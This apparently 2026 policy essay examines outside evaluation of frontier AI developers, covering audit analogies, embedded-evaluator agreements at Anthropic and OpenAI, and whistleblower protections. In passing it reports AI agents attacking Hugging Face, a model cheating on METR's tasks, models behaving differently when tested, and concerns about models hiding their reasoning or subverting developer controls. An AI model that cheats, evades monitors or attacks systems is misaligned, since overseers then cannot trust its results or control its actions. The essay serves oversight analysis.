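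Tirole's own remedy would be awkward to apply to AI, where it would mean paying evaluators a bonus for every dangerous finding. The supervisor he describes can't invent bad news, but an AI evaluator has some freedom to make a model look worse by how she tests it, so the bonus might encourage her to exaggerate. Rewarding accuracy would be better, if someone can measure it.

### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

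Gujarat, a state in western India, requires many of its more polluting factories to have an outside audit every year. Each factory used to choose and pay its own auditor, who reported pollution readings to the state regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and colleagues tested a different system and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

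The researchers worked with the regulator on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked about half at random for the new system, which ran in 2009 and 2010, and left the rest unchanged. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors at random, so factories could not shop for a lenient one. A central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee. Technical staff from engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the readings soon after the auditor's visit. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings matched the repeated ones.

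The researchers also took repeat readings at some of the other factories and found the usual audits unreliable. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the dust and soot that come out of a chimney, but the repeat readings showed that 59 percent did. Many of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, which suggests that the auditors often wrote down whatever number would pass.

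Under the new system, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a reading was within the limit. The share of such false reports fell from about 29 percent to about 6 percent. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so the reform changed how auditors behaved and did not merely bring in more honest ones.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average across the pollutants measured. If pollution levels followed a bell curve, that drop would move a factory from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which were also the factories the regulator was most likely to punish. Honest readings probably reduced pollution because the regulator could act on them, and in serious cases close a factory.

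The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The rechecks alone were a considerable threat, since an auditor who invented ten readings would have had about an 89 percent chance of at least one being rechecked, if the rechecks were independent of each other. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

### What would carry over to AI

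Central payment would be the easiest part to copy. Developers could pay a levy into a fund that hires the evaluators, so that no evaluator depends for income on the developer she is checking. Donations have a similar effect at METR, which announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. They let METR work without developers' fees, but developers still decide what access it gets.

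Random assignment is harder because few organisations can evaluate a frontier model, and they specialise in different dangers, whereas Gujarat had dozens of auditors who could all do the same job. Developers also have valuable secrets and want to vet whoever sees them. A compromise might let a developer strike out one or two names, as lawyers do with jurors, before someone else picks at random from the rest.

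Rechecks face a deeper problem, because most dangerous AI behaviour, unlike pollution, has no agreed measurement. Two competent technicians who sample the same chimney should get similar numbers, and the law sets the limit. But when METR tried to estimate the length of software task that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need, the result depended on how it treated the model's cheating. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded the attempts that involved cheating, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR considered none of these figures robust. A second evaluator who reached a different figure could not have concluded that METR was careless, let alone dishonest.

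But many safety promises concern simpler facts. Anyone with the logs can recheck whether the testers had the final model for four weeks, whether monitors covered a test, or how quickly staff answered an alert. The Gujarat method is therefore better suited to checking whether a company kept its promise than to judging how dangerous its model is.

Even an independent evaluator would need someone to act on its findings. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, that outside testers could not change companies' behaviour without other tools. The tools she named included measurement standards, ways to tell outsiders about failed checks, and a duty to fix what the testers find.

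### The pledges of September 2026

Until recently, developers mostly invited outsiders to test models that were almost ready for release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm inside a company long before its release, and the danger often depends as much on the company's controls as on the model. Models can also recognise when they are being tested and behave differently.

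On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to give outside teams "employee-like access". Rubio-Licht reports that Amodei wanted these teams to check whether a company was following its own safety practices and commitments. Anthropic committed to letting such evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised the same day that OpenAI would too.

Six days later the evaluators published their own terms in an open letter. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asks that evaluators have the same access as a company's senior risk assessors and be able to talk privately with staff and contact the board directly. Evaluators would control their reports, subject to time-limited redactions for reasons such as security and trade secrets. They would accept no payment that depended on their findings and would have no other significant business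 with the company. Several signatories run organisations that do this work, so they have an interest in generous terms, but they also know from experience what the usual terms prevent evaluators from doing.

OpenAI answered with its own principles on 22 September. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they include time for the company to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. Security researchers commonly allow such a delay for software flaws, since early publication would help attackers. That reason is much weaker when an assessor finds that a company broke a promise, because attackers can't exploit a broken promise.

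### Accenture's other business with Anthropic

Anthropic chose the consulting company Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the evaluation directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, which appears to conflict with the evaluators' letter.

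Anthropic's own standard, set out in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is easier to meet. Under it, evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has revenue of roughly $70 billion a year, so it could lose Anthropic's business and carry on, whereas a small research group might close if it lost its largest client. But a company can do a lot of business with a partner without depending on it. In Tirole's terms, the joint group gives Anthropic another way to reward a gentle report, and the Accenture managers who run it would have reason to hope for that reward.

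The United States treats financial auditors more strictly. In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned slightly more from consulting for Enron than from auditing it, and it approved accounts that proved badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress barred auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit. That rule would not apply to Faculty, because evaluating an AI model is not a financial audit.

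### The argument over publication

Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had agreed that they should have editorial independence. But as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two unnamed people in the Reuters article. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. One of the two people said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. By 8 October the talks with Anthropic appeared to have progressed.

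Both companies disputed parts of this account. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had previously worked with controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications. With new firms, it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides got to know each other. OpenAI said that it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve the full text, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions.

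Anthropic's distinction would give the least freedom to evaluators who are new to the company, and Faculty may be one of them. Some caution about an unfamiliar firm is reasonable, but new evaluators also have the strongest reason to please Anthropic, because it decides when they get more freedom.

The fear about trade secrets has some basis. METR has disclosed two security incidents of its own in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with a developer's source code would be a much more attractive target.

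On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access and METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic was also working with SecureBio, which evaluates biological risks, and was in early talks with others, including Hugging Face. METR was not paid for its previous review for Anthropic, which examined whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic had a chance to edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

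### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four agreements differ a good deal.

Apollo Research got the most detailed terms. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working within OpenAI for four months. The team will investigate whether training gives models a reason to subvert their developers' controls, whether tests can provoke such behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. OpenAI chooses which employees Apollo may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. According to Boise State Public Radio, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches it.

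Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can withhold information or ask for redactions to protect secrets, but has agreed not to hide something merely because it is unfavourable, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, quotes a term under which Apollo may publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI refuses to confirm something, which makes a refusal embarrassing, but an employee's warning could still stay out of the report.

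METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed. It can sample saved versions of the model, records of what the model did, and the monitors' logs. Within those limits, METR sets its own priorities. OpenAI has also agreed in principle to a broader assessment of its monitors, but the two sides had not settled its scope. OpenAI specified what METR's work would cover but did not commit to a number of weeks. Its description of the work lists models and records but no researchers to explain them, whereas the descriptions for Apollo and Transluce do include researchers. METR can publish its findings after OpenAI redacts confidential information. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the work was narrower than the survey METR had proposed.

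Transluce, a non-profit research lab, will have six weeks from early December to check OpenAI's own tests for deception, manipulation and reward hacking. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, it takes no payment, although OpenAI provides computing power and desks. OpenAI must approve each member of the team, decides on requests for more access, and provides researchers to give context. Transluce controls its report but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. It will send the full version to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes to that committee. The board will therefore receive findings that the public won't see, through a channel that managers don't control.

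The agreement with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, looks more like technical help than inspection. Goodfire's researchers will use its software to monitor training runs and help OpenAI fix faults. Their findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, ITPro reports, though Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. OpenAI did not announce a fixed length for the agreement or detailed rules on speaking to staff. Mowshowitz also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. If so, Goodfire is not desperate for OpenAI's money, but it is still awkward to report frankly on a possible buyer.

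Even with these limits, Apollo's six evaluators will have about 500 working days, far more than METR and Redwood had after the Hugging Face attack. Their three people had 18 working days between them and had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than that of human researchers.

### Whether OpenAI kept its pledge

The November agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the evaluators investigate and gives each of them different terms. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. Other critics, including three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, see the agreements as a retreat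 from the pledge.

Mowshowitz's more serious objection is that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. Amodei had named that as a purpose of embedded evaluators when Altman promised to match him. An evaluator could spend four months studying whether a model deceives its developers without learning whether managers shortened a test. The narrow scopes leave out the questions that an evaluator could answer most reliably from logs and that a second evaluator could most easily recheck.

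OpenAI's defence is that this kind of work has no standards yet. That explains why details such as how to handle employees' remarks might take time, but it is a weaker reason for withholding internal messages, because OpenAI already knows what its employees can read. The evaluators had also published minimum conditions two months earlier, and Anthropic says it gave METR employee-like access a month earlier, though outsiders can't easily check how similar that access is.

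Confidentiality is OpenAI's better argument. Internal messages contain customers' information, personal remarks and plans that a rival would want to see. But employees see some of this too, and the company manages the risk with contracts and access controls. It could do the same for an evaluator who agreed not to work for a competitor for a time.

Altman set no date for employee-like access, so OpenAI can still deliver it. The company has agreed to plan a second assessment with Transluce in early 2027. It would last about eight weeks and give Transluce broader access and information about how test results affect release decisions. If Transluce can then choose whom to interview and ask whether staff followed the safety framework, the November agreements will look like a cautious start.

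### The White House Accord

OpenAI presented its four agreements as support for a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The one-page accord contains four safety measures, including internal controls, independent outside evaluation and a role for a committee of each company's board. It doesn't specify how evaluators should do their reviews.

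Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force. No statute backs it, and it sets no penalty for a company that ignores it. Even a determined enforcer would struggle with its vague terms, because a company could hire a friendly consultant for a week and claim to have complied. A regulator might still sue a company for deception if it falsely told customers that it had passed an independent review, but the case would punish the false statement, not the failure to let an evaluator in.

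The Accord also gives companies a weaker standard. Mowshowitz thinks OpenAI has plausibly met it, and he is uneasy that the company mentioned the Accord in November but not Altman's pledge. A company with two overlapping promises can truthfully announce that it has kept the easier one, and many readers will assume no other promise was outstanding.

### Laws that require audits or regulate auditors

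Illinois's Senate Bill 315 requires frontier developers to have outside audits. California's Assembly Bill 1405, as introduced in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also take reports of misconduct by them. This would give the state some influence over who carries out audits.

Neither idea removes the basic conflict of interest if developers choose and pay their own auditors. Gujarat's audits were compulsory too, and they still missed most of the factories that broke the limit for particulates. A state register could help by excluding auditors who file false reports, but someone has to detect those reports first. In Gujarat that took a second set of measurements, and few customers or employees of an AI company could supply the equivalent.

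The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill that OpenAI supports, is closer to the September pledges. It would require frontier developers to embed outside evaluators, according to Rubio-Licht. A legal duty would greatly weaken a developer's threat not to invite an evaluator back, although the developer might still replace one evaluator with another.

Some industry leaders have suggested taking the choice of tester away from the developer. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, proposed a standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American stockbrokers. Brokers pay for that body through fees, but it chooses its own examiners and can fine or expel firms. The changes in Gujarat also included central payment and outside selection. Elon Musk suggested in September that rival companies test each other's models. A rival would be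 motivated to find faults but also to exaggerate them, and two companies that test each other every year might become lenient with each other.

The table rates how independent of the subject each arrangement is on the six parts. For Gujarat, publication means reporting to the regulator.

| Arrangement | Choice | Payment | Scope | Access | Publication | Recheck |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat, usual audits | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
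| Gujarat, new system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluators' letter (proposed) | No | Mostly | Partly | Yes | Mostly | Partly |
| Faculty at Anthropic | No | No | Unsettled | Unsettled | Unsettled | No |
| METR at Anthropic | No | Yes | Partly | Mostly | Mostly | No |
| Apollo at OpenAI | No | Unclear | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| METR at OpenAI | No | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
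| Transluce at OpenAI | No | Mostly | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | No | Unclear | No | Unclear | Partly | No |
| White House Accord | No | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | Unspecified | No |

Even the evaluators' letter leaves developers to choose who evaluates them. A board could change that without waiting for a law. In American companies listed on a stock exchange, a board committee appoints the financial auditor, so that the managers who prepare the accounts don't choose who checks them. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee could appoint the embedded evaluators the same way. Its members would still depend on managers for much of their information about the candidates, but they would have less to lose than the managers from an unflattering report.

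Developers could also arrange rechecks now. OpenAI has already vetted several evaluators, and it could ask one to repeat a random fifth of another's factual checks, such as which tests the monitors covered. The evaluators all know each other and may hesitate to embarrass a colleague, so it would help if each published the checks on which they disagreed.

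## Staff who hold their leaders to a promise

An evaluator who spends six weeks inside a company may never think to ask about a shortened test, but the engineers who ran it know it was shortened. Some of them may also care more about the promise than their leaders do. Months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, two employees warned executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to a letter that 20 House Democrats sent Sam Altman on 29 October 2026. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that models could ship on time. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, so it is third-hand (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). If it is accurate, the leaders knowingly accepted at least part of the risk, because their staff had warned them about it.

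In a case like this the usual principal-agent problem is reversed. The chief executive is the agent of the board and the public, and the engineer can see what they can't. Staff may care more about the promise than she does because many chose the job for its purpose, while she has to answer to investors. Former OpenAI employees wrote in 2024 that they had joined to make powerful AI safe and had resigned because they no longer trusted the company to develop it responsibly, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*.

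Staff who care more about a safety promise can still be wrong about whether it has been kept. An engineer who knows that one test was too short may not know about a safeguard elsewhere that makes up for it, and a researcher may call a decision a broken promise when she has lost an argument about priorities.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, a 1984 paper by the political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz, argued that critics who thought the US Congress put little effort into checking on government agencies had noticed only "police patrol" oversight, in which legislators use audits, hearings and site visits to inspect a sample of an agency's work for violations. The critics had missed "fire alarm" oversight, in which legislators set up procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions and complain, then step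 in when someone does.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that legislators sensibly prefer responding to complaints ("fire alarms") over looking for violations themselves ("police patrols"). Legislators who patrol spend most of their time on conduct that bothers nobody, and still miss most violations because they see only a sample. Complaints also help when a law is vague, since they show legislators which cases people object to.

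Outside evaluators are mostly patrols, and employees can be alarms. Suppose a company runs 1,000 tests a year and shortens five of them. An evaluator who checks 50 tests at random has about a 23 percent chance of finding any of the five. If four engineers know about each shortened test, and each has a 10 percent chance of reporting it, an overseer has about an 88 percent chance of hearing about at least one. But if fear cuts each engineer's chance of reporting to 1 percent, the overseer's chance falls to 18 percent, and the patrol becomes the better method. (The sum treats the engineers' decisions as independent, which is generous, since they would all be afraid of the same employer.)

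People who raise alarms therefore need protection, and they need it more at AI companies than they did when complaining to Congress. Those who complained to Congress were mostly outsiders, such as businesses hurt by an agency's ruling, and the agency could not sack them. When an AI company shortens a test, nobody outside is hurt until something goes wrong, so only employees can raise the alarm early, and their pay and shares depend on the company. Vladimir Pasechnik, a Soviet laboratory director, had to defect to expose Biopreparat.

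Even brave employees report only what they recognise as a problem. In June, OpenAI's on-call staff did not treat the agents' message board as a problem, but a patrol with access to the logs might have. Patrols can also check alarms, some of which will be false.

### Five ways to object

An employee who thinks her leaders are breaking a promise can argue inside the company, go to a regulator, talk to an outside evaluator, go public, or resign. People often do more than one of these.

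Internal dissent is usually the least risky option for staff, though they can still lose a promotion or a job over it. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that OpenAI fired a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. An overseer learns nothing from an internal objection unless someone passes it on. Representative Greg Casar, who led the October letter, had also led an earlier one, and the lawmakers complain that OpenAI's reply to it on 31 August left out the two employees' warnings about monitoring.

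An employee can give a regulator a detailed report in confidence, and the regulator can demand the records that would confirm it. But she may need to pay a lawyer, and if only five people know the facts, her managers may guess who spoke. Regulators can also act on objections to plans that are already public. Fortune reported that more than 30 people, including nine former OpenAI employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to intervene in OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general let the restructuring go ahead but obtained 20 concessions. According to Not For Private Gain, the most important was that directors must consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when making decisions about safety and security. Others also lobbied, so it is hard to say how much the former employees contributed.

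Talking to an outside evaluator can look safer than it is, because the company invited the evaluator in. The employee still has to judge which facts she may share, and a mistake can look like a leak. An evaluator can understand a technical complaint quickly and may be able to check it against the logs. This route therefore gives an overseer the most information when the evaluator is free to pass on what she learns. OpenAI's terms for Apollo Research limit what Apollo can pass on.

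An employee who goes public reaches every overseer at once, but she may breach a confidentiality agreement and make future employers wary. If she is careful, she will also leave out company secrets, which are often the details that would let anyone check her claim, so the public hears a strong opinion with little evidence.

Resigning can cost someone years of pay and shares, so it is good evidence that they are sincere, though weaker evidence that they are right. It also removes a knowledgeable person from the company. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, said that about 16 of its roughly 30 researchers on the safety of very advanced AI remained that August, and that the others had been "individually giving up" rather than coordinating. Their departures left those who stayed with fewer allies. He also described to Fortune (2024) a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research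 on the risks.

Outsiders learn more from a resignation when the person gives reasons. In response to Jan Leike's complaints in May 2024, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote publicly that it was fine if meeting the company's safety standard delayed releases, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024). Outsiders could later quote that sentence back to them. OpenAI's head of ethics and the leader of its Safety Systems team both left in 2026, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* reports, but an overseer who knew only that could not tell whether they had left in protest or for better jobs.

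### From exit agreements to an open letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he stood to lose nearly $2 million.

After Vox reported on the agreements, Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. The company released former staff from the promise. But a threat can keep people quiet without being carried out, so any overseer who had been reassured by their earlier silence was relying on very poor evidence.

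In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said that laws protecting people who report crimes did not help them, because most of the dangerous activity that worried them was legal. They asked companies not to use agreements that forbid criticism of risks; to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body; to build a culture that tolerates open criticism; and not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed.

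Staff have since won parts of this. OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, and California now requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. American law still mostly lacks protection for staff who go public.

### Pacing the Frontier

In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, an NPR report. They called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up.

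A company can easily dismiss three signatories but can hardly dismiss several hundred, so their numbers gave these employees some protection that Kokotajlo lacked. Signing therefore carried less risk, which makes each signature weaker evidence of how strongly the signer felt. The signatories were also requesting a new policy rather than reporting a broken promise, so they could sign without having seen anything go wrong at work. An overseer could still learn from the letter that concern about the pace extended well beyond a few people who had left.

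Two months later Dario Amodei and Altman both endorsed pacing the frontier. The letter may have made that easier, but so did the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher who warned publicly that AI could "kill us all in a decade". WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes the pressure his warning put on lawmakers. Coxon called METR's report on the Hugging Face attack a turning point for him, so outside scrutiny helped prompt his warning.

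### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI fired the safety researchers Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article published by Hindustan Times, gives the fullest account.

Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the Hugging Face attack. He says he argued internally that METR would not get enough access. Balesni also worked on the investigation, and was trying to get AI companies to agree not to build models that hide their reasoning. Current models write out much of their reasoning, so staff can check it for signs of trouble, but some new designs would write out less of it. Wang had signed "Pacing the Frontier", and the three researchers credit her with coining "pacing" in this sense.

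Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at Redwood, had drafted a similar proposal about readable reasoning. METR hired him to help analyse the records of the attack. Balesni says that OpenAI authorised him to discuss his own proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it. Korbak says he wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's internal Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

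On 1 September The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Later that month its security staff called in several employees, including the three, and asked the three to unlock their personal phones. The security staff found that some of the three had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI called the three into simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and dismissed them.

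On 8 October the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board and its safety committees. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, keep its models' reasoning readable and allow open discussion with outside researchers. They wrote that the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports their fear that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a "pretext for stepping away from those partnerships".

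OpenAI answered the next day. Its statement, reproduced by Financial Express, cites violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a "significant breach of trust" beyond anything in the letter. The company denied that it had ever fired anyone for raising concerns, praised the three for their willingness to challenge ideas, and agreed with them about readable reasoning. It told NPR that each had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

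| Point in dispute | OpenAI | The researchers | What could help to settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signal | Staff did not have approval to use it, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice, and talking to METR was Korbak's job | The written policy, and whether OpenAI enforced it against others |
| The leak | Investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker | All three deny leaking secrets, and Greenblatt denies being the source | The messages, some of which may no longer exist |
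| An executive's email | Told Wang she had accessed it repeatedly, but said publicly that the access itself was not a problem | She had access for recruiting, asked for its removal, opened one sensitive email by mistake and reported it | Email logs and her requests to the IT staff |
| Motive | Not safety concerns or speaking out | The stated reasons were a pretext | Internal messages about the decision |

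Outsiders cannot settle these points from what the two sides have published. The loss of the disappearing messages weakens both cases, because the messages could have shown a leak or cleared the people accused of one. It also makes METR's inquiry harder to check, since an investigator's private conversations with the company's contact are part of its record.

OpenAI says that it generally keeps employment matters private. That is a reasonable policy towards people it has accused of misconduct, but a weaker reason for not giving the three a written explanation, which they say they never received. The company had already fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks in April 2024. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that it was unclear what they were supposed to have leaked. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared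 a harmless brainstorming document with outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. The two similar disputes might mean that OpenAI has a habit of punishing critics, or just that it is secretive and its safety researchers talk to outsiders more than other staff do.

Critics also point to the timing of the firings. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), which Koch wrote with two other campaigners and former insiders, stresses that OpenAI fired the three two days after signing the White House Accord, which called for outside evaluators. But the dates prove little, because the leak investigation had begun before the Accord. OpenAI also did not break with METR, since it signed the November agreement with the group.

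### What an overseer could infer

If the dismissals were justified because the three exposed secrets, carelessly or deliberately, an overseer would learn little from them about whether OpenAI keeps its safety promises. She might still ask why researchers were using private phones for such sensitive work, and whether the approved channels were too slow or too narrow for an investigation that the company was partly improvising.

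If instead OpenAI fired them for pressing safety concerns or being frank with METR, it would have punished people for helping an inquiry that it had publicly agreed to. An overseer should then put less trust in any report that depends on OpenAI's staff speaking freely, including those from the embedded evaluators who arrived in November.

Colleagues may fall silent whether they believe that OpenAI punishes critics or that it punishes breaches of a rule whose limits they can't work out. An engineer with $2 million in future pay and shares at stake might want to tell an evaluator about a shortened test. If she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that she will lose her job for it, the expected cost is $20,000. If the dismissals raise her estimate to 10 percent, the expected cost is $200,000. Korbak says colleagues have told the three that they are now afraid to talk to outsiders. This account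 is second-hand and comes from someone in the dispute, but it is what one would expect from this calculation.

Silence from staff then becomes weaker evidence that all is well. Suppose an overseer thinks there is an even chance that a company has a serious problem. She also thinks staff would report a problem 80 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. If she hears nothing, she can lower her estimate of the chance of a problem to about 17 percent. If staff would report a problem only 30 percent of the time, she can lower it only to about 41 percent.

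The remedy depends on which account is true. If the problem is an unclear rule, OpenAI could publish it, with examples of what staff may tell an evaluator and through which channels. A clear rule would not reassure people who think the company fires critics on a pretext. They would need someone outside the management line to review the evidence. The Safety and Security Committee could appoint a lawyer to read the file and publish a conclusion without the private details. The lawyer would establish whether the rules existed before September and whether OpenAI had overlooked similar conduct by other staff. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November, including what the three had shared and with whom. Unless Congress obtained the records, it would also have to take the company's answers largely on trust.

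### What the law protects

California's Senate Bill 53 protects employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines narrowly. The protection covers reports to the attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with authority to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that her disclosure contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway.

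An older Californian law protects any employee who reports a suspected breach of law to the government or to a manager. Together, the two laws still leave gaps. Suppose an engineer at the invented company knows that testers had the final model for only nine days. If the company wrote the four weeks into its safety framework, giving testers less time probably breaks Senate Bill 53, and she can safely tell the attorney general. If the chief executive promised the four weeks only in a speech, she may have no breach of law to report, and a short test is not in itself a specific danger of catastrophe.

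Senate Bill 53 does not protect her in either case if she tells METR or a newspaper. It would therefore not cover Korbak's conversations with Greenblatt, although it might cover his complaints to managers about METR's access or unreadable models if he could connect them to a catastrophic danger. Similarly, a federal law on trade secrets gives people immunity for revealing secrets in confidence to officials or a lawyer to report a suspected crime or other breach, but not for revealing them to an evaluator. Contractors may run some of the tests, but Senate Bill 53's staff protections do not cover them.

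European law goes further. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It protects contractors, former staff and shareholders as well as employees, and an employer who punishes someone after a report must prove it had another reason. It also protects some people who go public, for instance if they reported to an authority that failed to act within the time limit, or if they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger. But the report must still concern a breach of EU law, and the directive probably does little for a researcher employed in San Francisco under an American contract.

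Congress has been considering the AI Whistleblower Protection Act since 15 May 2025, when Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it with support from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report security weaknesses, breaches of federal law, or a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger (The Legal 500, *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders*, 2026). The last category would include some conduct that is dangerous but legal, which is what worried the signatories of the 2024 letter. The bill offers no financial reward for reporting.

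KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026) describes how Grassley tried in late September 2026 to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block. The bill was still pending in early November. Unless it passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and someone would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control both chambers of the next Congress, but Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) warns that divided government makes the timing of any AI law uncertain.

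Another bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect the protection that staff in California already have. It would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to a sponsor's office cited in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December Representative Lori Trahan was reworking the bill to override only weaker state laws. The final wording would determine whether Senate Bill 53's staff protections survived.

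### Whether staff trust the channels

Frontier developers have published very little evidence on whether their employees know about these protections or would use them. The best survey data come from other workplaces. In 2010 the US Merit Systems Protection Board surveyed tens of thousands of federal civil servants. Among those who had reported wrongdoing and believed they had been identified as the source, about a third said they had suffered reprisals or been threatened with them. The share had been about the same in 1992, three years after Congress strengthened the law on whistleblowers. Respondents also said that whether their agency would act on a report mattered more to them than the fear of reprisal.

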